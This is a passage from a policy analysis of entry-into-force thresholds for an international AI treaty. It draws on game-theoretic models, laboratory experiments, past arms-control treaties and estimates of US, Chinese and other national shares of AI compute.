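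A state that did not know whether it would end up inside or outside the treaty would prefer a threshold of ten. The ten states share a total payoff of 10*T* under a threshold of *T*, so its average payoff is *T*. A state confident of staying outside would prefer a threshold of nine, which gives it 13.5. The other nine would get 8.5 each, less than the 10 they would get under a threshold of ten, but they might accept this if they believed that the tenth state would never join.

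Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, reach a similar conclusion for countries that differ from one another. Requiring every country to join would be efficient, but they find that the rule can leave room for at least one free rider when a country has bargaining power in the negotiations over the rule. In talks on AI, the states with the most bargaining power would probably be the ones whose restraint mattered most. A threshold low enough to excuse one of them might defeat the treaty's purpose, even if it looked like a reasonable compromise.

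A lower threshold also helps when some states are unable to ratify. Suppose each of the ten states has an independent 90 per cent chance of being able to ratify. The chance that all ten can is only 35 per cent, but the chance that at least eight can is 93 per cent. A threshold of eight therefore makes entry into force much more likely, provided that states able to ratify don't deliberately stay out.

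Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), in *Creating a good atmosphere*, examined which ratification level is best for a treaty on greenhouse gases. They found that the best level varies fairly little with circumstances, and that having many countries may improve a treaty's prospects. Large numbers can help because they make the share of states that ratify more predictable, although this appears to conflict with Barrett's result. With a hundred states and a threshold of eighty, the 93 per cent chance of reaching the threshold in the example rises above 99. Large numbers don't help an AI treaty that needs two particular powers. If each had a 90 per cent chance of ratifying, the treaty would fail about one time in five, however many other states joined.

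### When states are unequal

A treaty that counts unequal states alike can enter into force without leaving its members better off. Suppose that each state in the ten-state game still loses 5 by restraining itself, but that restraint by either of two large states gives every state 5, while restraint by any of the eight small ones gives every state only 0.625. Restraint by all ten still brings each state 15 in benefits. The eight small states could meet a count threshold of eight by themselves, but each would gain 5 and lose 5. The two large states acting alone would each have a net gain of 5. A threshold weighted by contribution, unlike a count of ratifications, would distinguish these cases.

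Harstad's *Flexible Integration* examines how freely a group such as the European Union should let its members opt out. It finds that flexible participation works better when members differ a lot and each one's choice has little effect on the others, and that the best arrangement combines a minimum number of participants with a rule that makes participation mandatory. A treaty can copy only the minimum, because no state can be bound without its consent. Still, the finding supports a low threshold for rules with small effects abroad, such as the Council of Europe's, and a requirement that all leading developers participate in a cap on AI training.

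### When others would go ahead anyway

A threshold of ten prevents free riding only if the other nine states would abandon the treaty when one refuses to join. Once one has refused, they have little reason to abandon it, because each gets 0 if they do and 8.5 if they agree on a new threshold of nine. Under the new threshold, the state that refused gets 13.5 instead of the 10 it would have had as a member. A state that expects the others to renegotiate therefore does better by refusing.

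Other governments can reason the same way, so membership could keep falling. If each government considers only the immediate effect of its own refusal, membership falls to the coalition of four. Governments that look further ahead would stop at eight. Each member of a coalition of eight gets 7. If one refused, others would follow until only four members were left, and the first state to refuse would end up with 6, so it stays. Finus calls this foresight "farsighted stability", and here it preserves most of the benefit that a firm threshold would have secured.

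Some models assume that everyone stops cooperating when a group leaves. Finus objects that this implied punishment is very strong. With suitable payments between members, it makes full participation stable, so these models can't do much to explain why governments so often fail to cooperate.

Writing a fallback into the treaty has a similar drawback. In *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt compare rules that require everyone to join, rules that require only some, and rules that ask for everyone first but accept fewer if that fails. They describe unanimity as the most effective once a group has established it. In the ten-state game, with a fallback of nine, every government would know in advance that its refusal alone would not stop the treaty.

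Lowering a real treaty's threshold is harder than the game suggests, which makes the original threat more believable. For example, the states that ratified the nuclear test ban have not bypassed its 44-state rule in thirty years.

The two-power game does not have this problem. If B refuses, A could bind itself alone, but it would get −4 instead of 0. A therefore has no reason to lower the threshold, and B knows that refusing will keep the treaty from entering into force. A demand for full participation is credible when the other states could not gain by going ahead without the one that refuses. This favours naming only the key actors, because governments would be tempted to renegotiate a rule that also named states they did not need.

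### The price of the last ratification

A state whose refusal would stop the treaty can ask for something in return for joining, which economists call hold-up. If ten states must ratify and the other nine would each gain 10 from the treaty, they would in principle pay the last state up to 90 in total to join. Russia was in roughly this position once the Kyoto Protocol could not enter into force without it.

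The demand is partly a bluff, since the last state would also lose 10 if the treaty failed. The others have to guess how long it is willing to wait. If all ten states try the same tactic, their demands can easily add up to more than the treaty is worth, and each delays, hoping to be last.

With a threshold of nine, no single state is decisive, but states have another reason to delay. Once eight have ratified, either of the remaining two can bring the treaty into force. The one that ratifies gets 8.5 and the one that stays out gets 13.5, so each may wait for the other. Two powers can avoid hold-up more simply by depositing their ratifications at the same time, as the superpowers did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because then neither is last.

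Concessions can also make an agreement possible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that even a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning the AI race might join a treaty, given plausible values for the prize and the risk of disaster, and that a laggard could offer concessions if the leader still refused. Suppose that, in the two-power game, A is far enough ahead to expect 3.5 from an open race, while B expects −2. Mutual restraint, worth 3 to each, would not attract A. If B gave up 1 of its 3 to A, A would get 4 and B would keep 2, and both would be better off than if they raced.

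Concessions can include voting power as well as money. In *Optimal Voting Rules under Participation Constraints*, Macé and Treibich (2017) study voting in international unions that countries can join or stay out of. They conclude that a union should give extra voting weight to countries with the least incentive to take part, and that vetoes for some countries may help when nobody can enforce the union's decisions. For an AI treaty, this would support giving a reluctant power a stronger position on the executive council, though smaller parties would then have less say over inspections on that power's territory.

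### An outsider that gains as others hold back

Most of this theory comes from work on pollution. When four of the ten states cut their emissions, all ten benefit, and the six outsiders do no more harm than they would have done without a treaty. In an AI race, however, an outsider can also use the others' restraint to overtake them.

To represent this, suppose that every outsider takes 1 from every state that restrains itself. Members of a coalition of four, who each gained 1 before, would now lose 5 each. At least seven states would have to join before members gained anything. A state that left a complete agreement would get 22.5, up from 13.5 before, so the gain from leaving would rise from 3.5 to 12.5. Under these assumptions, a low threshold would let a treaty take effect that harms the states bound by it. The larger gain from leaving also makes it more important that the other parties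 are free to stop complying when a key actor leaves.

The danger of the technology, however, gives the outsider a reason to hold back, since a catastrophe would hurt it too. Fudenberg and Koh model both effects. A rival's progress lowers a firm's profits, but if development gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when that risk is low, but when it is high, racing no longer makes sense for either, and they can hold back without outside enforcement. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, so a treaty that required both powers to ratify could help them settle on restraint. If both governments thought the risk was low, they might still ratify to avoid an expensive race, but each would want to keep racing in secret, so the agreement would depend almost entirely on its inspectors.

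## Experiments and ratification data

Most formal models of entry-into-force thresholds assume that each player cares only about its own payoff. Economists have tested this assumption by paying volunteers to play games based on these models. Players often refused agreements that would have earned them money, apparently because others would have earned more by staying out. Studies of real treaties examine governments rather than volunteers, but they can't easily separate the effect of an entry-into-force rule from negotiators' reasons for choosing it.

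### Going ahead without everyone

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, recruited 164 people at the University of Amsterdam and put them into groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, every player received 20 points and could contribute any number of them to a common fund. In one version, each point in the fund earned all four players 0.4 points, so a player who contributed a point lost 0.6 points while the group received 1.6 in total. In the other version, each point earned every player 0.65 points.

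In each version, 44 of the players could also set up an organisation whose members had to pay in everything. Each player first said whether they were willing to join. The willing players were then told their number and voted, and the organisation went ahead only if they all agreed. Its members shared a cost of 2 points, and outsiders could keep their money. The constitution of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization gave states a similar second decision.

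The table shows the payoffs in the 0.4 version if outsiders pay in nothing, and how often the willing players went ahead.

| Willing players | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | How often they went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 3% |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 4 | 31.5 | – | 69% |

Without an organisation, a player could expect about 20 points if nobody paid in. Three willing players who cared only about money should therefore always have formed one, but they usually refused. In the 0.65 version, three members would have received 38.3 points each, but they went ahead only 37 per cent of the time. When all four players were willing, they went ahead 91 per cent of the time.

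Groups formed an organisation in 43 per cent of rounds in the 0.4 version and about 60 per cent in the 0.65 version. Most of these organisations included all four players. In the 0.4 version, players contributed an average of 10.6 points, compared with 5.0 in control groups that could not form an organisation. In the 0.65 version, the averages were 14.1 and 12.4, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Failed attempts to form an organisation may have reduced contributions in that version. When no organisation formed, players contributed 8.5 points, compared with the control groups' 12.4, although this difference was only marginally significant.

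Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to fairness, since in the 0.4 version each of three members would gain about 3 points while the outsider would gain 24. But the same four people played all 20 rounds, so some may have refused to make the fourth player join next time. The share of organisations that included everyone rose from 70 per cent in the first five rounds to 86 per cent in the last five, which fits either explanation. A government could also refuse a treaty out of resentment or to put pressure on a holdout.

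### Voting on the threshold

Governments normally settle a treaty's threshold before they decide whether to ratify. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, followed the same order in an experiment. They put 72 people into twelve groups of six, which stayed together for 20 rounds. Each round began with a vote on how many members a coalition would need, and the number with the most votes won. Players then decided one at a time whether to join, and could see whether the coalition would fail without them.

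A player who contributed gave up 10 points and earned everyone in the group 4.5 on average. Each player ended up with 10 points if nobody contributed and about 27 if all six did. In half the groups, however, contributions after the third earned nothing, so three contributors produced the full benefit. In those groups, each member of a three-player coalition got about 13.5 points and each outsider about 23.5.

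| | All six contributions useful | Only three useful |
|---|---|---|
| Most common threshold | six, in 86 of 120 rounds | three, in 59 of 120 rounds |
| Coalitions formed under that threshold | 82 of 86 | 28 of 59 |
| Coalitions formed under any threshold | 102 of 120 | 57 of 120 |
| Average number of contributors | 4.8 | 1.95 |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 80% | 32% |

The last row counts only what players earned above their starting points. McEvoy and colleagues report total earnings of 87.5 and 68.7 per cent of the maximum, but players would have had 37 and 54 per cent by doing nothing. They compare their 87.5 per cent with an average of 60.5 per cent in the Amsterdam experiment and attribute the difference to the vote on the threshold. The Amsterdam figure already excludes the starting points, so it should be compared with about 80 per cent, not 87.5. The games also differed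 in ways other than the vote.

The coalition failed in 31 rounds even though three members were enough and the group had voted for a threshold of three. In 18 of those rounds, the player who blocked it had voted for that threshold. These players seem to have wanted others to form the coalition without them.

A player interested only in money would still have joined when the coalition depended on their joining, because 13.5 points is more than 10. But each member ended up 10 points behind three outsiders and level with two fellow members, an average of 6 points behind the rest of the group. In the model of inequality aversion that McEvoy and colleagues use, a player refuses to join if each point of that average gap bothers them at least as much as losing about 0.58 points.

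In 31 of 120 rounds, groups went further and set a threshold of six when three would have been enough. Where players had equal payoffs, members got 13.5 points either way, so the higher threshold only took 10 points from each player who would otherwise have stayed outside. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that a similar dislike of free riders may explain why some environmental treaties require more members than they need.

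### Unequal players

In half of McEvoy and colleagues' groups, three players earned 5 points from each contribution and the other three earned 4. This inequality made little difference overall. The largest gap appeared when only three contributions were useful but the group had set a threshold of six. Equal groups formed the coalition all 12 times, while unequal groups did so 10 times out of 19. These rounds came from at most three groups of each kind, so one or two stubborn players could account for the difference.

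The inequality in the experiment also has little relevance to AI. Some players gained more than others, but everyone contributed the same amount, so no player mattered more to the result. None of the experiments described here compares a count threshold with a weighted one. Experimenters could test this with two large players who contribute three units each and four small players who contribute one unit each. Under a count threshold of four members, the small players could form a coalition with only 40 per cent of the total contributions. A weighted threshold of 80 per cent would require both large players, and experimenters could measure how often they used that position to demand a better deal.

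### Weaker rules, cheating and trade

Gerber and colleagues found that players did not set up more institutions when a requirement that everyone join was relaxed, even though a lower threshold should make agreement easier. Unanimity therefore remained the most effective rule. Laboratory conditions favour unanimity, though, because nothing outside the game stops a willing player from joining, while a willing government can lose an election or a parliamentary vote.

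In *Not It*, McEvoy found that players rushed to opt out when a coalition did not need everyone and free riding paid more than joining. In *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, McEvoy and Stranlund (2016) found that coalitions formed less often as the payoff gap between members and free riders grew. That gap could be very large under a cap on AI training.

Most of these experiments forced members to keep their promises. An earlier experiment by McEvoy and co-authors (2008) let members break them and made the coalition pay for enforcement. Contributions fell, partly because many members cheated and partly because a coalition needed more members to be worth the cost. Requiring everyone to join raised contributions significantly. The parties to an AI agreement would also have to pay for inspections, so a threshold that looks high enough before counting that cost may be too low.

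In *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2017) let groups choose between a prisoner's dilemma and a tipping game. The tipping game's best stable result was better than the dilemma's, though it could fall short of the ideal. Many groups kept choosing the dilemma, and those that eventually switched did better. Negotiators could make the same mistake by insisting on an ambitious AI treaty that no state has reason to obey, when states would comply with a more modest one.

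Trade penalties are one way to give governments a reason to join. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), Barrett and Dannenberg tested linking cooperation on trade to cooperation on a shared problem. Linking helped in some conditions and hurt in others, depending on how much players stood to gain from trade compared with solving the shared problem. They argue that, at best, it gives players a good outcome to coordinate on but doesn't ensure that they reach it. Members could therefore lose trade under the ban on chip sales in the If Anyone Builds It draft without getting the holdouts to join.

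### What ratification dates can show

When many governments ratify a treaty in quick succession, they may be encouraging one another, or they may all be responding to the same deadline. For example, the European Community ratified the Montreal Protocol two weeks before the treaty's planned start date, and it probably would have hurried even if Japan had not just joined.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, tries to separate these explanations for the Montreal Protocol. In his model, each government decides in every period whether to join, and membership becomes more valuable over time. Each ratification speeds up the next if it makes joining more attractive, and delays it if it makes free riding more attractive. Wagner estimates the model using countries' ratification dates.

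The method doesn't rely on comparing different treaties, so it avoids the problem that negotiators choose different rules for different subjects. But it has only one ratification date for each country, and it requires assumptions about how the benefits of membership grow. If those assumptions are wrong, a general rise in enthusiasm can look like the influence of other members. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban also gave countries a strong reason to follow their trading partners, and a treaty without such a ban might not spread in the same way.

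The Kyoto Protocol has more ratifications to study, but most are weak evidence of willingness to accept a limit, because developing countries had no cuts to make. Fewer than forty countries had targets, and the fifteen EU members among them had agreed to ratify together, so a statistical study that treated these as fifteen independent decisions would overstate its evidence. The data could still show which kinds of government ratified early, but not what a different threshold would have done, because every country faced the same one.

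### Why comparing treaties misleads

Measuring the effect of the rule itself requires comparing treaties with different rules. Nine of the arms control treaties described earlier could not take effect until particular states ratified them. This count excludes the Treaty of Tlatelolco, because states could waive its conditions. Five of the nine entered into force within two years of signature: the two naval treaties, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Of the four treaties that required only a set number of ratifications, from any states, the Mine Ban Treaty was the only one to enter into force that quickly.

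The treaties that named particular states entered into force faster, but it would be wrong to conclude that naming them was the cause. With only thirteen treaties, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance about a third of the time if the rule made no difference. More importantly, the named powers had usually written the treaty and wanted it. Their support explains both why drafters could risk requiring their ratification and why they ratified quickly.

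The bias can also run the other way, when drafters choose a strict rule because they expect trouble. Suppose 100 treaties deal with easy subjects and 100 with hard ones. Whatever their rule, 90 per cent of the easy treaties enter into force within five years, but only 30 per cent of the hard ones do. Drafters use a strict rule for 20 of the easy treaties and 80 of the hard ones.

| Rule | Easy treaties in force | Hard treaties in force | Total in force |
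|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 18 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 42 of 100 |
| Lenient | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 of 100 |

Strict rules appear to reduce the success rate by 36 percentage points, although in this example they have no effect. A researcher who could separate easy subjects from hard ones would see the same success rate under both rules among either. Separating them is difficult in practice, because much of a subject's difficulty comes from what governments privately expect of their rivals. The nuclear test ban has this problem, because several governments demanded its 44-state rule when they already doubted that India, Pakistan or Israel would join.

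A larger sample would reduce the role of chance but not this bias. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Barbara Koremenos analyses 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty collection and argues that negotiators design clauses to fit the problems they face. If she is right, an entry-into-force rule partly reflects how difficult the negotiators expected cooperation to be.

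Her sample also leaves out treaties that never entered into force, because governments can register a treaty with the United Nations only once it is in force. It could not include the nuclear test ban or the Geneva arms traffic convention, for example. A strict rule that blocked half of all treaties and delayed none of the others would look harmless in such data.

Negotiators' views could help fill the gap. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016) surveyed delegates to climate talks about which participation rules they preferred. If researchers also asked delegates how likely each major country was to ratify, they could compare treaties whose drafters had similar expectations but chose different rules. They would need to interpret the answers carefully, because a delegate whose government wants to delay a treaty has reason to praise a high threshold.

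### Where the laboratory and history disagree

Both kinds of evidence suggest that people dislike being bound while others stay free. Three willing players in Amsterdam turned down a profitable organisation, much as Britain refused to control its arms exports unless its competitors did too. Kosfeld and colleagues see a parallel in the reaction to the American withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol, when Australia's environment minister, Robert Hill, said he did not think the protocol would succeed without the United States. But Hill may have been right that it would not work. Governments that refuse to go ahead alone often have practical reasons that the players did not, such as the risk of losing sales or falling behind a rival militarily.

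The experimental results and the ratification record conflict on unanimity. In the experiments, groups of six formed their coalition 95 per cent of the time under a unanimity rule they had voted for. But the adapted Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, which also required every party to ratify, never took effect, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still has not been ratified by nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires.

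The number of players explains part of this. If the six players were equally reliable and decided independently, each must have joined about 99.2 per cent of the time. At that rate, 44 players would all join only 70 per cent of the time. When three members would have been enough but the group demanded six, the coalition formed in 22 of 31 rounds, which implies, under the same assumptions, that each player joined about 94 per cent of the time. At that rate, 44 players would all join only 8 per cent of the time, while two players would both join 89 per cent of the time.

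This calculation is too optimistic about a treaty between the United States and China. The players earned small sums, and a group that failed could try again a minute later. They didn't have to persuade a parliament, and they couldn't hide their actions or build a weapon while the others held back. Every player also gained from the agreement by design. There are few real cases with two dominant powers, and the quickest, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, didn't ban the tests that both wanted to continue.

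## The rules applied to present shares of AI capability

A weighted threshold for an AI treaty needs national figures that no government publishes in full. Public estimates consistently put the US share of the world's AI compute at roughly three-quarters. The main estimates of China's share differ by only about five percentage points, but that difference determines whether any threshold could require both countries to join without requiring any others.

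### Compute by country

The best-known national shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), which compiled public information on about 500 large AI computing systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains the data, puts the May 2025 shares at about 75 per cent for the United States, 15 per cent for China and 10 per cent for all other countries combined. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power, so adding a few large missing systems could change the shares.

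A newer count, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, instead tracks where the chips went. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late stage of manufacture, so customs records can show where most of them went, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Of the AI compute supplied since 2022, 72 per cent ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent or so, with India at 1.6 per cent, according to the Indian news outlet ABP Live.

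The American share is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarises the same data, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The figures of 15 and 10 per cent for China do not show that its share has fallen, because one dataset counts large systems that researchers could identify and the other counts chips.

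### The threshold that needs both powers

In 2025, the United States held 75 per cent of AI capability, China 15 per cent and all others 10 per cent. The United States alone would meet a threshold of 55 per cent. China could neither bring the treaty into force nor stop it, so the rule would give China no influence.

At a threshold of 80 per cent, the United States would need five more points, which it could get from countries other than China. China is indispensable only if the threshold is above 85 per cent, the combined share of every country except China. The threshold can be no higher than 90 per cent if the United States and China must also be able to bring the treaty into force by themselves.

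The same steps work for any shares. If the American share is *u* per cent, the Chinese share is *c* per cent and the combined share of all others is *r* per cent, then *u* + *c* + *r* = 100. *T* is the minimum percentage the clause requires.

- China is indispensable if *u* + *r* < *T*, which means *T* > 100 − *c*.
- The two powers are sufficient if *u* + *c* ≥ *T*, which means *T* ≤ 100 − *r*.

A threshold can satisfy both conditions only if 100 − *c* is less than 100 − *r*, so China's share must exceed the combined share of all countries other than China and the United States. Such a threshold also makes the United States indispensable if its share is at least as large as China's. The range of suitable thresholds is *c* − *r* percentage points wide, or five points on the 2025 figures.

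On the October 2026 figures, no threshold makes China's ratification necessary and ratification by the two powers sufficient. China's ratification is necessary only if the threshold is above 90 per cent, and the two powers can meet it on their own only if it is no higher than 82 per cent.

| Threshold | With shares of 75, 15 and 10 | With shares of 72, 10 and 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | United States alone is enough | United States alone is enough |
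| 80% | United States needs China or some of the others | United States needs China or some of the others |
| 88% | United States and China are both needed, and are enough | United States needs either China and a third of the others, or most of the others without China |
| 95% | both powers and half of the rest are needed | both powers and most of the rest are needed |

An 88 per cent threshold, chosen from the 2025 figures to require both the United States and China, would not serve that purpose if the depositary applied the newer figures. The two countries could no longer bring the treaty into force by themselves, and the United States could do so with other countries while China stayed out.

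The calculation assumes that every other country might ratify. If countries with 10 of the remaining 18 points were certain to stay out, a threshold of 81 or 82 per cent would require both powers to ratify, but no other country. But drafters would have to guess which countries would stay out, and a wrong guess could remove China's veto.

Drafters could also leave the other countries out of the calculation, as the Kyoto Protocol left out developing countries. If the annex counted only the United States and China, they would have about 88 and 12 per cent of the total, and a threshold of 90 per cent would require both, which the treaty could do more simply by naming them.

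### Counting something else

The choice of what to count can matter more than the percentage a treaty requires. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) measures the power capacity of AI data centres. It finds that the United States had 67 per cent of the 13.8 gigawatts it identified for 2024, and projects 73 per cent for 2030. China would be second that year with 2.5 gigawatts, or about 5 per cent, and Britain third with 1.4. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have 15 per cent of world compute, Europe 5 and other countries 11, which leaves 69 per cent for the United States.

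The result is different again for chip design, where MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts the American share, including design software, at 85 per cent and China's at 5 per cent.

| What the treaty counts | US | China | All others | Thresholds that need both powers and nobody else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| known large AI systems, May 2025 | 75 | 15 | 10 | above 85, up to 90 |
| AI compute supplied since 2022 | 72 | 10 | 18 | none |
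| AI data-centre power expected in 2030 | 73 | 5 | 22 | none |
| compute forecast for 2031 | 69 | 15 | 16 | none |
| chip design | 85 | 5 | 10 | none |

Counting compute by owner might produce a suitable threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Europe 2031 uses the same ownership data to put China's share at about 11 per cent, measured by electrical power. The remaining share, roughly 18 per cent, includes other American companies, such as xAI. If those companies own more than seven percentage points of it, China has a larger share than all countries other than the United States combined. The estimate is shaky because it mixes computing power with electrical power, and because the ownership data leave out chips smuggled into China.

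The United States and China lead other countries by much more in frontier models than in data centres. They account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Poleg's chart, which uses Epoch AI's database of notable models. If the United States had 86 per cent on this measure, China 12 and all other countries 2, any threshold above 88 per cent and up to 98 would require both powers to join, but no other country. But a single large training run can change a year's figures, and Scher and colleagues note that only some models have confident estimates. A country with enough chips to train a frontier model would also get no credit for them until it had trained one.

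Measuring capability by chip manufacture would reverse the ranking. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and MacroPolo puts its share of advanced chips in general at 90 per cent. TSMC supplies two of the three critical AI chip components that Epoch AI tracks, the processor wafers and the advanced packaging. The third, high-bandwidth memory, comes mostly from South Korea. With 90 per cent of the total, Taiwan could block entry into force under any threshold above 10 per cent, even if the United States and China both ratified.

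### Six rules and four refusals

Named-state rules and capability lists require little of this arithmetic. The table below compares them with the other rules, using the October 2026 shares. It shows whether a treaty could enter into force if one state refused to join and every other state ratified. The capability list is hypothetical and consists of twelve states that host the largest AI data centres or control an important stage of chipmaking. "Most of the list" means any nine of the twelve.

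| Rule | United States refuses | China refuses | A chip-making state refuses | A new developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ratifications | in force | in force | in force | in force |
| 55 states with 55% of compute | blocked | in force | in force | in force |
| United States and China | blocked | blocked | in force | in force |
| United States, China and 20 others | blocked | blocked | in force | in force |
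| the full capability list | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked if the list now includes it |
| most of the list | in force | in force | in force | in force |

A training cap could enter into force without the United States under either the fifty-ratification rule or the rule requiring most of the twelve listed states to ratify. Its parties would then hold at most 28 per cent of the world's AI compute. The second rule is still harder to meet than it looks, because any four of the twelve could block the treaty by staying out.

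The 55/55 rule gives a veto to the United States but not to China. If China refused to join, the treaty could still bind the United States while Chinese companies kept developing their models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest of them would catch up in about six months. The Senate would probably not accept that risk. It could make American ratification conditional on China's, as Britain made its ratification of the arms traffic convention conditional on that of other arms exporters. The American share would then not count until China joined, and the other countries could not reach 55 per cent without it, so China would in effect have a veto.

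Requiring 20 other states to join, as well as the two named powers, makes the treaty look less like a private bargain. It also gives the rest of the world some collective leverage, because the two powers would have to wait for 20 governments that might want something in return, such as access to chips. But it doesn't guarantee that any of the 20 makes chips or could train a frontier model.

### If a chip-making country stays out

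ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. If the Netherlands refused to join, it could not soon train a frontier model, but it could let ASML sell those machines to other countries outside the treaty. Its refusal would do little harm to a six-month pause, but over several years the sales could help another country build up a supply of chips that the parties didn't control.

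The United States already has some power over chipmakers abroad. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule that tightened the licensing of chips for Chinese companies. Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung soon began to pause shipments to several of them, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Neither Taiwan nor South Korea had to ratify anything. This makes it less important to give every chip-making country a veto, but relying on American power would leave a treaty dependent on American enforcement, which ChinaTalk thinks is in doubt. China might also refuse a treaty under which the United States, its main rival, could tighten or relax chip controls alone.

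### If a new developer reaches the frontier

No entry-into-force rule can bind a country that newly develops AI capability and refuses to join. The rule can only delay the treaty's entry into force until that country ratifies, which would give it a veto when its capability made delay most dangerous.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that if the United States and China both stopped, the next developer would take about two years to catch up. A rule naming only those two countries would therefore leave about two years to bring in others.

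Those two years would begin when the leaders stopped advancing, not when they signed. If both powers keep advancing while the treaty waits for its last ratification, the third country may stay just as far behind. But if they observe the cap provisionally, it catches up during the wait. If the ratifications required by a capability list took two years, the whole period could then pass before the treaty legally bound anyone.

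Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a country outside an agreement that acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. Building the data centre may not take long. He cites Epoch AI data in which the fastest frontier data centre took around four months to build, and the quickest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows 12 months. The main obstacle for a newcomer would therefore be getting the chips and the expertise, and export controls can directly affect only the chips.

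### Compute that nobody can count

China's compute is especially hard to measure. A Federal Reserve note (2026) gives its Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and there is little information about China's computing infrastructure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gave two independent estimates in April 2026, one based on chip supply and the other on the demands of Chinese models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, but ChinaTalk was confident only that the figure was right to within an order of magnitude.

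Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty about China's share. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. If the estimate of about 1.3 million for the rest is right, China had between 1.6 and 2.9 million. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share could have been between about 9 and 17 per cent.

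That range is wide enough to change the result. With the American share at 72 per cent, China needs more than 14 per cent to outweigh the remaining countries combined. Uncertainty about smuggled chips alone therefore leaves open whether a threshold can require both powers and no other country.

Governments would also have reasons to misreport their compute. A country just below the share needed for a veto would want to exaggerate its total, while one that planned to break the cap would want to hide some. Using a single register for the threshold and the later inspections would discourage both kinds of misreporting. Inspectors would expect to find every declared chip, and a government that hid chips would lose influence over entry into force, though a country determined to cheat might still accept that loss.

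Even honest governments could disagree about which unit to use. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but 10 per cent of the compute, because it relies more on weaker chips. H100-equivalents also leave out memory and the speed of connections between chips, which matter a great deal for running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute as usually measured. A treaty has to settle on one unit, and each would favour the countries that own the chips that do well on it.

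### A fixed or moving baseline

Fixing the shares at adoption would help an AI treaty avoid the confusion over tonnage that surrounded the ballast water convention, but the figures would soon cover only a small part of the world's compute. Total compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, the compute that existed at adoption would make up only 9 per cent of the total two years later.

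Growth may now be somewhat slower. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total computing power grew at this rate, the amount that existed at the start would still make up only 16 per cent of the total after two years.

National shares can stay stable while total compute grows, so an old table of shares can still be accurate. The American share of new compute was almost constant from 2022 to 2024. It then rose by at least 15 percentage points in about two years, three times the width of the range that would have suited the 2025 figures.

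A moving baseline keeps the figures current but lets governments influence them. American export controls affect how much compute China has, so the United States could reduce China's share, and perhaps remove its veto, while the treaty awaited ratification. China would have good reason to reject such a rule. It could also delay ratifying until its chip industry had grown, though Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

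### Capability in the hands of companies

Treaties bind governments, but companies own most AI compute and can place it almost anywhere. The two largest powers therefore don't control it the way they control nuclear weapons. An American company's data centre in Malaysia could count towards the share of Malaysia, the United States or the country whose developers rent it.

This choice affects China most. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute abroad, mostly at three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor. If the 10 per cent of world compute inside China is four-fifths of what its companies use, their full share is about 12.5 per cent. Moving the extra 2.5 percentage points to China would leave other countries with 15.5 per cent. China's share would be much closer to theirs but still smaller, so no threshold could require both powers without also requiring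 other countries.

If the treaty instead counted compute by location, chips in Malaysia that Chinese companies use would count as Malaysia's when it ratified. The American rule of November 2026 is based on who owns the customer. It requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese-owned companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, including companies that are Chinese only through their ultimate parent. A treaty could use the same test, but applying it would require access to rental contracts as well as customs records.

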